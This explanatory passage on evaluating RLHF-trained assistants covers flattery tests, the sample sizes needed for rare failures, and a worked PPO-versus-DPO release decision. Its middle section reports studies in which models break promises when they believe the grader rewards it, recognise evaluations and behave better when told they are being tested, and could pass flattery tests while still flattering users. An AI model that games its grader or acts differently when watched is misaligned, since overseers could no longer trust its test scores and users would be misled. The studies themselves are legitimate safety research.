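A simple test for flattery has the user object after the model answers a question correctly, and counts how often the model abandons its answer. Another test asks the same question with and without a mistaken opinion from the user, and counts how often the opinion changes the answer. Scripts can easily run both tests on thousands of questions.

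In every case, the comparison with the starting model matters more than the score. If the starting model gives in to 12% of objections and the trained model gives in to 21%, training made the model worse, even if 21% would be a good score on a public leaderboard.

### Rare failures

If a developer reads $n$ answers and finds no failures of a given kind, they can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about $3/n$. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 answers with no failures, and ruling out one in 100,000 takes about 300,000. At a rate of one in 100,000, a service with 500 million weekly users, as ChatGPT had in April 2025, would still produce 5,000 failures a week if each user received one answer.

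Finding failures that rare by random sampling would take too many samples to be practical. Developers can look for them deliberately, by writing prompts meant to provoke them or by reading the answers with the highest proxy rewards, where over-optimisation is most likely to appear. Neither method estimates how often users will meet the failure, but a gradual release does, although it exposes the first users to the harm.

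### Models that recognise the grader

All of these checks assume that a model behaves the same way whether or not someone is grading it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested that assumption in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They used checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from a reinforcement learning run aimed at capabilities, before any safety training.

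One experiment tested whether a model does what its developers want or what it believes its grader will reward. Because the two usually coincide, the researchers gave the model beliefs that set them in conflict. They trained one copy of a checkpoint on invented documents, such as news articles, in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents in which the roles were reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

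| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended almost entirely on what it believed the grader would reward. Without any invented documents, it broke the promise about as often as the 87% copy did. The gap also tended to grow during training in 14 coding evaluations about harmless style choices, although the size of the trend varied.

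To validate the method, the researchers applied it to a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had separately trained to cheat for reward. The average gap was 86 points in that version, compared with 33 in the original model.

A model like this could pass a flattery test because it recognises the test, then flatter users afterwards. Højmark and colleagues add that training against the bad behaviour may teach the model only when to avoid it. In their summary for OpenAI's blog, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), they advise developers to look for the tendency in checkpoints during training.

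The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), an attempted replication, compared checkpoints of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find it. This was a course project on one model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it is evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. Both studies concern training on tasks with automatic checks, so neither shows what training against a learned reward model does.

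Recognising a test is a separate ability, and it did change in Olmo 3. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* counts how often the model remarks that it is being evaluated. Such remarks were rare after pretraining, became common after fine-tuning on examples, nearly vanished after DPO and returned with reinforcement learning. The post cites other research in which the same awareness inflated safety scores. If that holds elsewhere, a policy trained with reinforcement learning could score higher on a safety benchmark than a DPO model simply because it recognises the test more often.

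Developers can measure part of this problem by running a test twice and telling the model in one of the runs that it is being tested. When peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, told Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 that a task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, it took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of runs, down from 34% without the notice. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the notice made almost no difference (57% without it and 53% with it). The author calls these results tentative, and they come from a single task. A large difference between the two runs means that the test score understates the fault. A small difference is less informative, because the model may have recognised the test without being told. The best protection is to test with ordinary user prompts that have nothing to mark them as a test, which is another reason to sample prompts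 from real traffic.

### A worked release decision

Suppose a company runs an assistant whose traffic is 70% everyday chat, 20% coding and 10% health questions. It has trained a reward model on its preference data and wants to know whether to release a PPO policy. Its team writes down four rules first:

1. People must prefer the new model to the starting model overall, with the whole 95% interval above 50%.
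2. No topic may have an interval that lies entirely below 50%.
3. If PPO doesn't clearly beat DPO, the DPO model becomes the candidate.
4. The new model must not be significantly worse than the starting model on facts or flattery.

Before training, the reward model ranks 71% of chat pairs, 66% of coding pairs and 58% of health pairs correctly. In the best-of-N check, as $N$ rises from 4 to 16 to 64, people prefer the winners 60%, 66% and 65% of the time on ordinary traffic, but 54%, 51% and 44% of the time on health questions. Stronger selection by this reward model makes health answers worse, so the team removes health prompts from reinforcement learning and trains on the rest.

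During training, an AI judge prefers the policy to the starting model 57% of the time at 3 nats, 61% at 8, 62% at 15 and 58% at 25, each with a margin of 3 points. The team had decided to take the earliest checkpoint whose score was within the margin of the best score, so it takes the one at 8 nats. At that checkpoint, the reward model still ranks 68% of on-policy chat pairs correctly, and the judge agrees with people as often as it did at the start.

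The final tests use new prompts, with 2,200 comparisons for each overall result and 800 for each health result.

| Test | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred to the starting model, all traffic | 58% ± 2 | 57% ± 2 |
| Preferred to the starting model, health | 45% ± 3 | 51% ± 3 |
| Factual questions answered correctly (starting model: 78%) | 75% | 78% |
| Right answers given up when the user objects (starting model: 12%) | 21% | 14% |

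In a direct comparison, people prefer PPO to DPO 51% of the time, with a margin of 2 points. Against best-of-8, PPO wins 52%.

PPO passes the first rule comfortably, so a team that tested only the overall win rate would have released it. But it fails the second rule, because health answers got worse even though the policy never trained on health prompts. It also fails the third, because a 51% win rate is within the margin of a tie. On 1,000 factual questions, it got 90 wrong that the starting model had right and 60 right that the starting model had wrong, a difference that would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. The rise in abandoned answers, measured on 500 conversations, is well outside its margin of about 5 points.

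The DPO model passes all four rules, although its health result does not rule out a loss of up to about 2 points. The checks took about 17,000 human comparisons in total, or 570 hours at two minutes each. The team releases the DPO model to a small share of users first, withholds the PPO policy, and spends its next labelling budget on health answers.
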